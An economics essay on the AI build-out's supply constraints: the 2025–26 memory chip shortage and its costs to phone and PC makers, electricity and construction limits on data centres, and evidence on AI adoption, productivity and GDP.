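Carvalho and colleagues used these results to build a model of the Japanese economy. In the model, the disaster cut GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points, compared with 0.21 if firms in the disaster area had not traded with firms elsewhere. Actual growth fell by about 0.43 points, but Japan also lost much of its nuclear power after the Fukushima accident, and other economists have blamed the lasting fall in industrial output on the loss of energy. Power shortages might account for part of the national loss, but they cannot easily explain why close trading partners of firms in the disaster area did worse than distant ones, because shortages would also have hurt firms with no links to the area.

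Car makers ran short of chips in 2021, and many of the missing parts were simple controllers that cost a few dollars each. In September, the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would reduce that year's production by 7.7 million vehicles and revenue by $210 billion, or about $27,000 for each vehicle not built. Car makers lost less profit than revenue because they saved the cost of the other parts and charged more for the cars they did build.

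### From lithography machines to servers

Most steps in the AI computing supply chain have few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. Foundries use these machines to make chips designed by other companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, earned about 70 per cent of the world's foundry revenue in 2025 and makes most of the leading AI processors.

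AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor. SK hynix of South Korea had 57 per cent of HBM sales in the third quarter of 2025, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint quoted in Lapedus's *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*. Counterpoint expects Samsung to take the lead in 2027. HBM is a kind of DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer and phone. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 38 per cent of DRAM revenue, SK hynix 29 per cent, Micron of the United States 21 per cent and CXMT of China 9 per cent, according to Counterpoint data in ifeng's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

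Advanced packaging plants join the memory to the processors, and server makers install the finished modules in servers. Newswav's *AI boom is reshaping the global memory industry* describes packaging as a constraint equal to chipmaking. Much of this work happens in Taiwan, which the Bank of Korea describes as the link between Korean chipmakers and American technology companies, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026).

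Capacity grows slowly at most of these steps. A new chip factory takes at least two years to build and equip, according to *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* from CIGI, a Canadian think tank. Delivering chipmaking machines and converting existing production lines also take years, according to Mike Howard, a memory market analyst at TechInsights. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* forecasts no relief from SK hynix's new plants before late 2027, and Supply Chain Connect's *AI Boom Drives a Memory Shortage* dates Micron's new factories to 2027 or 2028. Server assembly is probably the easiest step to expand because it needs no such factories.

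Relieving one shortage can expose another. When the supply of ordinary server processors improved in late 2026, cloud companies ordered more memory to go with them, and memory makers could not fill the orders.

Extreme ultraviolet machines are about as hard to replace as any input, which is one reason governments can use export controls on them. Ordinary memory is much closer to a commodity. If an earthquake stopped one company's factories, buyers could turn to other makers, at least until those were at full capacity. They lose that option when all the main makers move capacity away from ordinary memory at the same time, as happened from 2025.

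### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

The memory shortage followed a glut. According to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*, the industry held 31 weeks of memory inventory in early 2023, and conditions returned to normal by 2024. Demand for AI servers then grew faster than memory makers could add capacity.

Memory makers first moved capacity to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each unit of HBM displaces more than one unit of ordinary memory, so total output falls. CSIS notes that all three leading makers have acknowledged favouring HBM.

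AI companies also began buying ordinary memory. *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), by TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm that tracks memory prices, reports that cloud companies built more general-purpose servers as well as AI servers as they moved from training models to running them for customers. AI agents, which carry out tasks by running other software, seem to have added to this demand. Counterpoint finds that cloud data centres used to have four AI processors for every ordinary one and now have two, and that the ratio is moving towards one to one.

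This second source of demand may have mattered more for other industries. According to Counterpoint figures reported in GamesBeat, HBM prices fell in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while ordinary memory prices rose sharply. HBM's share of DRAM revenue also fell. By then, data centres were bidding against phone and computer makers for largely the same chips.

In late 2025, TrendForce (2025) observed that cloud companies could be flexible on price, which was forcing other buyers to pay more to secure supplies. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) describes memory makers' inventories in the second quarter of 2026 as historically low. In *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), TrendForce expected memory makers to increase output in 2026 mainly by upgrading existing lines.

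The table shows TrendForce's figures for revenue and for contract prices, which memory makers negotiate with large buyers. The third-quarter revenue data come from Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

| Quarter | Contract price of ordinary DRAM, change on previous quarter | Revenue from all DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50%* | $54 billion |
| Q1 2026 | +93–98% | $97 billion |
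| Q2 2026 | +58–63%* | $155 billion |
| Q3 2026 | – | $193 billion |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15%* | – |

*Forecast made shortly before or during the quarter. A dash means no figure.

If the forecasts were right, ordinary memory cost 4.4 to 4.8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as it had three quarters earlier. Counterpoint's data show a similar increase. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 per cent higher than a year before, while the amount of memory shipped rose only about 4 per cent, so the average price per unit of memory was about 4.5 times as high.

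Official Korean figures show that prices kept rising later in the year, but more slowly. Chip export prices rose 14.1 per cent in the third quarter, about a third of the rate in the first two quarters, according to Edaily's *반도체값 숨고르기…상승률 3분의 1로 둔화* (2026). The contract price of a standard 16-gigabit chip rose from $45 in July to $51 in November, according to 박's article on the trade ministry's figures, *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (2026). The price of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, fell slightly in November.

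### Who paid more and who made less

Smartphone production kept shrinking late in 2026 as makers used up their stocks of cheaper memory, according to TrendForce research reported in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026). Memory makers were still moving capacity to servers, so phone makers could not get all the memory they wanted even at the higher price. The clearest measure of the lost output is Wang's estimate of a nearly 20 per cent drop in smartphone processor shipments in 2026.

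Computer makers faced some of the steepest price increases. In February, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast that PC memory prices would at least double in a single quarter. Memory makers then reduced shipments to PC makers, according to EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*, even though demand for PCs had already weakened. By the end of the year, laptops containing expensive memory were reaching shops, which held back sales. PC makers kept buying memory because they expected even less supply in 2027, and some considered returning to an older type of graphics memory to save money.

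Older memory also became expensive. The three leading makers left these products to smaller Taiwanese firms such as Nanya, whose revenue rose 60 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Makers of televisions and home networking equipment, which often use older chips, had fewer suppliers.

The effects on cars, medical devices and telecoms are much less certain. In June an industry coalition warned the American government that prices in all three could rise, according to Uko (2026), *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*. A policy report in August made a similar warning about cars, phones and computers, described in McGreevy (2026), *New report warns AI data center boom squeezes memory-chip supply*. Neither warning measures lost output. The coalition was also asking for government help, so it had a reason to stress the danger.

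AI companies have also had to pay more for memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory accounts for 47 per cent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. It forecasts 68 per cent in 2027, with total capital spending up 50 per cent. These figures imply that spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall by about 9 per cent in 2027. Price increases have slowed since TrendForce made that forecast in August, but even if the forecast proves too high, memory has become a limit on the AI build-out.

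### Higher costs before any gains

AI demand has affected phone makers much as a disaster at a supplier would, because memory output barely grew while data centres took a larger share of it, leaving less for other buyers. Phone makers gained nothing in return at first, so anyone who judged AI's early effects on the phone industry by its output would conclude that AI had harmed it.

The shortage also shows how quickly a sector's weight can change when its product is scarce and hard to replace. Quarterly DRAM sales rose from about $41 billion to $193 billion in a year. That is a rise from about 0.14 to 0.64 per cent of world GDP (roughly $120 trillion a year), though hardly any more memory was made. An input-output table from 2025 would have understated how much memory mattered to its buyers in 2026.

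Most of the extra half a per cent of GDP is a transfer from the buyers of memory to its makers. The makers could have spread it by spending more at home, but Korean makers have done so only to a limited extent. 潘 (2026), in *韩国AI相关出口额3年激增约305%，韩国央行为何“泼冷水*, reports a Bank of Korea study which found that exports of AI-related goods roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2026, while the jobs they supported rose by only about a fifth. Every 100 won of these exports added 18 won of value in other Korean industries, about half the average for the country's five main export industries. Samsung and SK hynix earned about 81 per cent of the increase in listed companies' operating profits in the first three quarters of 2026. The Bank of Korea also found that consumer electronics prices had already risen sharply.

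### How long it lasts and how much it matters

Memory is a small part of the cost of most products, so even a large rise in its price might do little harm. If memory made up 10 per cent of the cost of a phone and its price rose to 4.5 times its earlier level, the phone would cost 35 per cent more to make. If memory made up 0.5 per cent of the cost of a car, the same rise would add less than 2 per cent. The car maker could therefore outbid the phone maker for the same chips, which fits the evidence that phone makers have cut output while the warnings about cars mostly concern prices.

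But the argument assumes that firms can get chips by paying more, which car makers could not do in 2021. They had cancelled orders early in the pandemic, and when they wanted the chips again, the factories were full of other customers' orders. Long-term contracts could have a similar effect now, since they reserve much of the memory makers' output for cloud companies and may leave little for firms without contracts. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two or three quarters. TrendForce, by contrast, expected total shipments to rise in the last quarter of 2026. Both could be right if the cuts fall on buyers without contracts, but that would leave smaller firms in other industries worst off.

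The price rises are already slowing. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that consumer electronics firms are struggling to absorb higher costs. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) reports, using TrendForce data, that about half of all purchases are now covered by price caps in long-term contracts. According to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), TrendForce expects quarterly price increases to slow to 0–5 per cent by late 2027, and Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of that year.

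Memory would still be expensive after prices stopped rising, however. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts together imply that memory will cost between 8 and 31 per cent more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Counterpoint does not expect most of the new factories to start production until 2028. Phone makers would therefore face two or three years of expensive memory, long enough to drop cheaper models or lose customers permanently.

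The new factories might then produce too much. Memory makers have gone from shortage to glut before, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the possibility of renewed overcapacity. CIGI reports hoarding by traders and manufacturers, which makes demand look larger than it is. Memory makers also have plenty of money to build with, as TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* expects the three largest to earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. The Bank of Korea warns that demand could weaken if AI products earn less than investors hope, data centres open late or financing dries up. TechInsights thinks long-term contracts may soften the usual swings between shortage and glut, though they would offer less protection if customers ran short of cash.

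A chip glut would hurt Korea, where chips made up just over half of exports in November 2026. It would help phone and computer makers, who would get cheap memory from factories built for AI. Internet companies benefited in a similar way after 2001, when they got cheap capacity on the fibre-optic cables that telecoms firms had laid during the dot-com boom.

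## Electricity and construction as limits on the build-out

Electricity is much harder to move and store than memory chips, which a manufacturer can sell to the highest bidder anywhere in the world and the customer can keep in a warehouse. Power plants have to generate electricity at almost the moment people use it, because storing large amounts is still expensive. It also travels only along wires that take years to build, so spare power in Texas does little to relieve a shortage in Virginia. Nearly every industry uses electricity, so a data centre that takes a large part of a region's supply competes for power with almost every other employer there.

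### How much power data centres use

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity worldwide in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. (A one-gigawatt power plant running nonstop generates about 8.8 TWh a year.) The agency expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 per cent of the world's electricity. It made nearly the same forecast in 2025. Investment has boomed since, but shortages of chips and power equipment have made faster growth before 2030 less likely.

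AI's demand for electricity may not level off, because people are moving to heavier uses even as the electricity needed for a given task falls at least tenfold a year. An AI agent or a video generator can use hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity as a model answering a short question.

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from the federally funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 per cent of the country's electricity. It counts the servers that companies have bought or plan to buy and multiplies by the electricity each would use. For 2030 it projects 649 TWh, or 11.8 per cent of the total, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. The projection depends most on how much power servers are assumed to draw while answering users and while idle. Raising both by half adds 133 TWh.

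These forecasts conflict. Smith and colleagues forecast that American data centres will add 457 TWh between 2024 and 2030, nearly as much as the 465 TWh that the IEA expects data centres worldwide to add between 2025 and 2030. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that total American electricity use will grow by a little over 420 TWh in five years. The US Energy Information Administration expects total American use to grow by only about 2 per cent a year in 2026 and 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026).

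The most likely reason is that Smith and colleagues assume every server gets power, whereas the IEA allows for grid shortages. Part of the gap may therefore be servers that would be delivered before there is electricity to run them.

Even current electricity use by American data centres is uncertain. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, estimates it at 256 TWh, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*. The Energy Institute's annual report, covered by Canary Media, puts it at nearly 313 TWh for 2025. A year's growth cannot explain the difference between these figures and 192 TWh.

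### Waiting for wires, turbines and electricians

The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) places six obstacles to new data centres on a timeline that runs to six years. Four concern electricity (gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines), and the other two are memory and advanced packaging. In April 2025 the agency reported that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in rich countries and that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. According to Berkeley Lab, developers of American power plants finished in 2023 had typically asked for a grid connection almost five years earlier.

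Developers can often complete a data centre in two or three years, so the building may be ready well before its power supply. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 per cent in 2025, which lengthened the wait for other buyers, including utilities with no data centres to serve.

Some of the queue for grid connections is not real demand, because developers plan more projects than they will build and often ask for larger connections than they need at first. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country uses at its peak (the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*). Hoarding similarly inflated orders for memory chips. But grid operators still have to study each application, so projects that are never built delay the others.

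The labour constraint is harder to measure. *The Rise of AI*, a report from the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank that favours gas, found that American spending on data-centre construction rose from about $10 billion a year before ChatGPT to more than $50 billion. It describes strain on the workforce but does not estimate how many workers are missing. There are reasons to expect a shortage of electricians in particular. Most American electricians train through apprenticeships of four or five years, so higher pay now will add few new ones before 2030. Utilities also need electricians and line workers to extend the grid, so data centres compete for labour with the projects meant to power them. Higher pay can draw electricians away from building offices and housing, but that raises the cost of those buildings.

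Construction is likely to remain a bottleneck because language models can speed up design and permit applications but do little to help workers pull cable.

### What other customers pay

Suppose a region's power plants and wires cost $10 billion a year to own, and customers buy 100 TWh, so each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents of fixed costs. If data centres buy another 10 TWh and the region has capacity to spare, the charge falls to 9.1 cents. If the region has to meet the same extra demand by building new plants and lines that cost $2 billion a year, the charge rises to 10.9 cents.

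The IEA describes the same two possibilities, and there is evidence for each. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price for the year from June 2025 was about nine times the previous year's. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that data centres, including some not yet built, accounted for $9.3 billion of that auction's $14.7 billion total. The auction for 2028–29 ended 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's reliability requirement, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation* (2026). That is roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors.

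Nationally, however, researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle found that average retail electricity prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew more, because utilities could spread their fixed costs over more sales.

The two findings are compatible. The study of states covers years when many grids still had spare capacity and AI was a small part of demand, while PJM has run short. Data centres therefore probably raise prices where supply is tight. The evidence does not support blaming them for rising bills everywhere, and in 2026 fuel has been a large separate cause. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) reports that the war in the Middle East disrupted gas supplies and raised the cost of generation in many regions. The agency has called the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz the "largest energy shock in history"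 (quoted in Evans 2026, *IEA*).

Who pays also depends on regulators. If the data centre has to cover the $2 billion in the example, its neighbours' bills need not rise. Households would help pay for unneeded wires if the utility spread the cost over all its customers and the data centre then used only half the power it asked for.

### Local opposition

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data-centre construction, by CNBC's count, and nearly every result went against the industry. The IEA also lists public acceptance as a growing problem, because people worry about their bills, the environment and AI's effect on jobs.

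A refusal in one town may only move a project to the next county. Refusals matter more if they spread to the few places where data centres cluster. Data centres in Virginia already use 25 per cent of the state's electricity, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. *Powering Intelligence*, a study by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues for the power industry's research institute, EPRI, projects a share of 39 to 57 per cent by 2030. In its middle scenario, data centres use more than a fifth of the electricity in eight states. Developers can outbid other buyers for a turbine, but winning over a town is less predictable. Paying for the town's new power lines would remove one common objection.

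### Energy use in the sectors that adopt AI

AI also changes how much energy its users need. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, estimate this for the United States. They begin with ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up, from the same source as the OECD's simulations, and match each occupation to the buildings, factories or vehicles where its members work. This gives the amount of energy that AI could affect. The change in that energy use is then

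change = affected energy × [(1 − saving per unit of activity) × (1 + rise in activity) − 1]

If AI cuts the energy needed per unit of activity by 15 per cent, and cheaper production leads firms to produce 50 per cent more, energy use rises by 27.5 per cent (0.85 × 1.5 = 1.275). If activity rises by only 11 per cent, energy use falls by about 6 per cent. These round numbers are close to what He and colleagues find for industry and for commercial buildings.

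| Sector | Energy AI could affect (TWh a year) | Change if every firm adopts AI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | 1,230 | −60 | −150 to +20 |
| Industry | 1,320 | +370 | +140 to +640 |
| Freight and commercial transport | 1,000 | +330 | +120 to +590 |
| Total | 3,550 | +630 | +150 to +1,210 |

*Converted from quadrillion British thermal units. All fuels count, including diesel and gas. The changes are medians, so they do not add up exactly.*

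Whether a sector's energy use rises or falls depends almost entirely on how strongly activity is assumed to respond. Energy use rises when the response passes a threshold that is nearly the same for commercial buildings, industry and transport. He and colleagues chose a range for commercial buildings that lies wholly below this threshold and ranges for industry and transport that lie above it. Energy use in industry and transport therefore rises in over 99 per cent of the simulations, but this is not evidence that it would rise in reality.

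Nobody has measured the response to AI, so the assumed responses come from studies of earlier technologies, including ride-hailing and self-driving cars. A more conservative reading of the same studies halves the total. The larger figure seems too high for industry because it implies a rise of roughly half in the affected quarter of industrial activity, whereas the OECD simulations project small productivity gains for much of manufacturing.

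He and colleagues describe their total as several times the 176 TWh that American data centres used in 2023. Their total is about the same as the 649 TWh that Smith and colleagues forecast for data centres in 2030. Much of the increase would come from diesel and gas, so it would strain the grid less than an equal amount of data-centre demand. It would also come later, since observed use of AI covers 17 per cent of work in commercial buildings and under 1 per cent in industry and transport.

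The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. The effect is modest because the growth would be mostly in services, which need little energy. Known uses of AI could save about 3 per cent if firms adopted them widely, so the two effects might roughly cancel.

The National Center for Energy Analytics expects digital demand to add as much as 1,000 TWh a year to electricity use by the early 2030s. It expects the extra wealth AI creates to use the equivalent of five billion barrels of oil over ten years, or about 850 TWh a year. These figures do not support its claim that this wealth will raise energy use far more than AI itself.

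### Ways around the grid

Electricity is a small part of what a data centre costs, so developers can afford to pay a great deal to avoid waiting. The National Center for Energy Analytics estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $10 billion for the building and $20 billion for the processors. If the building lasts twenty years and the processors five, together they cost $4.5 billion a year, and power at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour adds $0.7 billion. Doubling the price of power would add another $0.7 billion, or about 13 per cent, to the yearly cost, while leaving the processors idle for a year would waste $4 billion.

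This is why developers are building their own gas plants. About a third of planned American data centres would generate power on site, mostly from gas, according to a study by the research firm Cleanview reported by E&E News. This is costly because a data centre without a grid connection has no backup when a generator fails, and its demand can swing by more than half within a second. The IEA calculates such a site needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than its demand. The agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas by 2030, mostly in the United States. That would serve perhaps 9 to 21 gigawatts of demand, compared with the 52 gigawatts of average growth forecast by Smith and colleagues. Only about a fifth of the American projects have begun clearing land or building, and the projects all need the same scarce turbines as the utilities.

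Flexible demand could help sooner. Utilities build the grid for its busiest hours, so it has spare capacity most of the time. A data centre that agreed to stop drawing power for the 50 busiest hours of the year would lose 0.6 per cent of its running time, and might connect years earlier because the utility would not have to expand the grid for it. Batteries could cover many of those hours. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, though their owners may use them only to smooth their own demand unless grid operators pay for access.

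Building abroad is a less effective way around these limits. 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese report on the IEA's annual outlook, says that data centres are pushing grids towards their limits worldwide, and He and colleagues note that Ireland put a moratorium on new connections for them. Cheap gas makes the Gulf attractive, but the IEA reports that data centres in conflict zones have come under attack. China is the main exception. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that China's electricity use will grow by 5.5 per cent in 2026, compared with close to 2 per cent in the United States, but export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy.

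Electricity is therefore more likely to delay the build-out than to stop it. The IEA sees a chance of faster growth after 2030, once makers of turbines, transformers and chips have expanded. A delay would still affect other sectors, because a factory that wants to install robots or electric furnaces before 2030 may have to wait in the same queue as the data centres, with less money to get around it. Binder's model also had energy as the slowest essential industry to double.

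## What adoption, investment and productivity data show

AI's demand for memory and electricity has already raised costs for phone makers and some electricity customers. Statistics on AI use, output and prices could show whether productivity gains from AI have begun to spread too. So far, spending on data centres has risen sharply and many more firms report using AI, but economists have found only weak signs that output per hour has risen as a result.

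### Who uses AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous fortnight. The share that had rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation by the consultant Kent Applied. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the information sector, which includes software publishers, at 39.7 per cent in early May and finance at 33.9 per cent. Poets and Quants for Undergrads, an education news site, gives later figures of 43.7 per cent for information, 37.6 per cent for professional services and 36 per cent for finance. Mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants have the lowest shares.

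AI use in health care is slightly above the national average, but nursing homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices. This fits Jones and Tonetti's expectation that physical care will be among the last work machines take over. Adoption also seems to be spreading beyond offices. In the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), which covers five large sectors, worker-reported AI use grew fastest in manufacturing.

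Other sources find far more AI use. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a corporate card issuer, and reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of firms use AI. Much of the difference probably comes from which firms each source covers. The Census figure counts all firms equally, whatever their size, and only 20.8 per cent of businesses with fewer than five employees use AI, compared with 38.8 per cent of those with 250 or more. Ramp's customers may also be quicker than most firms to try new software.

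Changes to the Census Bureau's question about AI use make long comparisons unreliable. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services". It then asked about use in any business function, and the recorded rate jumped (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Bureau reworded the question again in October 2026, and the rate for health care fell by 3 points within two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, links the latest change to the executive order on that term.

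None of these surveys measures how much work AI does. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If it let them get 30 per cent more done in those hours, they would get about 1 per cent more done in a 40-hour week. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

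### Software and its customers

The information sector has had the highest rate of paid AI use in Ramp's data since 2023, and programmers were among the first to hand much of their work to AI. If AI makes software cheaper to write, customers should see lower prices, or more and better software for the same money.

Official software prices, by contrast, have risen. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report the increase in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, and suggest that new AI features may be part of the reason. Software could still be getting cheaper relative to its usefulness. If a program costs 10 per cent more and is 25 per cent more useful, its price for the same usefulness has fallen by 12 per cent, but statisticians find such improvements hard to measure.

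Value added in computer systems design rose at an annual rate of 12.2 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 and 23.4 per cent in the second, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026). That industry includes IT consultants and others who may have little to do with AI, and the figures do not show whether its staff produced more per hour or had more orders. Carollo and colleagues find that AI developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's sales, so some of its growth comes from selling AI itself.

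Investors may expect AI to cut software companies' profits. Shares in companies that sell software by subscription fell in February 2026, and *AI and the global economy*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), treats the fall as an example of AI disrupting an industry. If customers could write their own programs or buy from cheaper rivals, they would gain what the established companies lost, but official price data do not yet show this.

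Some of the productivity gain made by programmers may already appear in other industries' data. If statisticians miss a fall in the true price of software, they underestimate both the output of software companies and the amount of software their customers use. Those customers, such as insurers, then seem to make the same products from fewer inputs, so their measured productivity rises.

A survey of American executives in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this kind of error could be common. Respondents say AI helps mainly through innovation and extra demand, and less through cutting costs. Improvements in a product are harder to record than cuts in its price. The measured gains at these firms are also smaller than the executives perceive, which could mean that the measures miss something or that the executives are too optimistic.

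### Productivity and AI use by sector

Syverson finds in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, that American output per hour has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, up from about 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s. But the improvement began before ChatGPT appeared, when AI investment was still small.

To look for AI's part in the change in national productivity growth, Syverson compared sectors. He calculated each sector's contribution to that growth by multiplying the sector's own productivity growth by its share of all hours worked. He then subtracted the average contribution in 2007–19 from the average in 2019–25, and compared the change with the share of the sector's firms that used AI in 2025, giving larger firms more weight.

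Productivity improved more in sectors that used more AI, but the correlation is weak enough to be chance. It is weak largely because of retail, where productivity sped up a great deal although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be chance. Syverson warns against relying on that result, since dropping the sector that fits a pattern worst will usually strengthen the pattern.

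The design also makes gains in small sectors hard to see. Information employs roughly 2 per cent of American workers, so its productivity growth would have to rise by 5 percentage points a year to add 0.1 points to the national figure. Retail, with about a tenth of workers, would need a rise of only 1 point. The comparison is therefore more useful for identifying which sectors lifted the national average than for testing whether AI raised productivity in the sectors that use it most. Nearly half of the later period also came before ChatGPT's release.

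Sectors that were already doing well may simply have been quicker to adopt AI. Makridis, Highfill and Samuels provide some evidence of this in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, which compares the same industry, such as finance, across states. Where workers reported using AI more often in 2025 and early 2026, output had grown faster after 2020. AI can hardly explain all of the difference in growth, which began before generative AI was widely available and is measured only through 2024. The pattern also disappears when they use Census figures for whole industries instead of the workers' reports. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the growth.

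Employment figures raise the same difficulty. Aldasoro and colleagues find that between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in the American sectors most exposed to AI. They measure exposure by the share of data scientists in a sector's workforce, which picks out technology-heavy sectors. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, attributes many of the layoffs that technology companies blame on AI to excessive hiring during the pandemic (reported in 冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*).

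Economists also disagree about what the national totals show. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, saw signs of AI in the data after a large upward revision in March 2026. Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. Mihov calculates that total factor productivity did not drive the growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025, and that it has fallen in 2026. If so, output per hour rose for other reasons, such as more equipment per worker. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, guesses that AI has added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, or less than 0.1 points a year.

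A slow start would not rule out large gains later. Syverson and others call the expected pattern a productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm of 100 people moves five of them from serving customers to redesigning its work around AI. Sales fall by 5 per cent and hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls, although the five are building something valuable. Once the new methods work, sales rise without any recorded investment, and measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity. For earlier technologies, the period of understatement could last well over a decade. The explanation is plausible and resembles what happened with computers, but it is hard to test early on because a technology that will never pay off can produce the same data at first.

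### Why the build-out adds little to GDP

GDP counts only what a country produces. When an American company buys a $1 million server assembled in Mexico, investment rises by $1 million, statisticians subtract $1 million of imports, and GDP stays the same.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the boom's effect on GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that imports made up about 90 per cent of the spending on computers, 80 per cent on communications equipment and 10 per cent on construction. This implies that about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, leaving domestic spending of roughly 0.3 per cent of GDP. The model also gives an effect of 0.3 per cent, after the Fed raises interest rates in response. Including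 the effect of higher share prices brings the total to 0.6 per cent.

These figures replace a much more dramatic estimate. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported Furman's calculation that the economy would barely have grown in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology. That calculation did not subtract imports. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, subtracted them for the first three quarters of that year.

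| 2025 | GDP growth | Technology investment, less imports | Consumer spending | Output of technology industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Second quarter | 3.8 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Third quarter | 4.3 | 0.2 | 2.4 | – |

*GDP growth is in per cent at an annual rate, and the other columns give contributions in percentage points. A dash means no figure.*

In the first quarter, technology investment contributed more than 1 point before subtracting imports. The last column is larger than the investment column because it also includes services that technology companies sell, such as AI services. It overlaps with the other columns, so adding it to them would count some activity twice.

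The buyer determines how those services enter GDP. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign firm's use of an American data centre counts as an export. A bank's subscription is an input, so it raises GDP only if the bank produces more with it. But when an AI developer rents a data centre to train a new model, the rent counts as investment in research. AI companies can therefore raise GDP by buying from one another, without any other industry becoming more productive.

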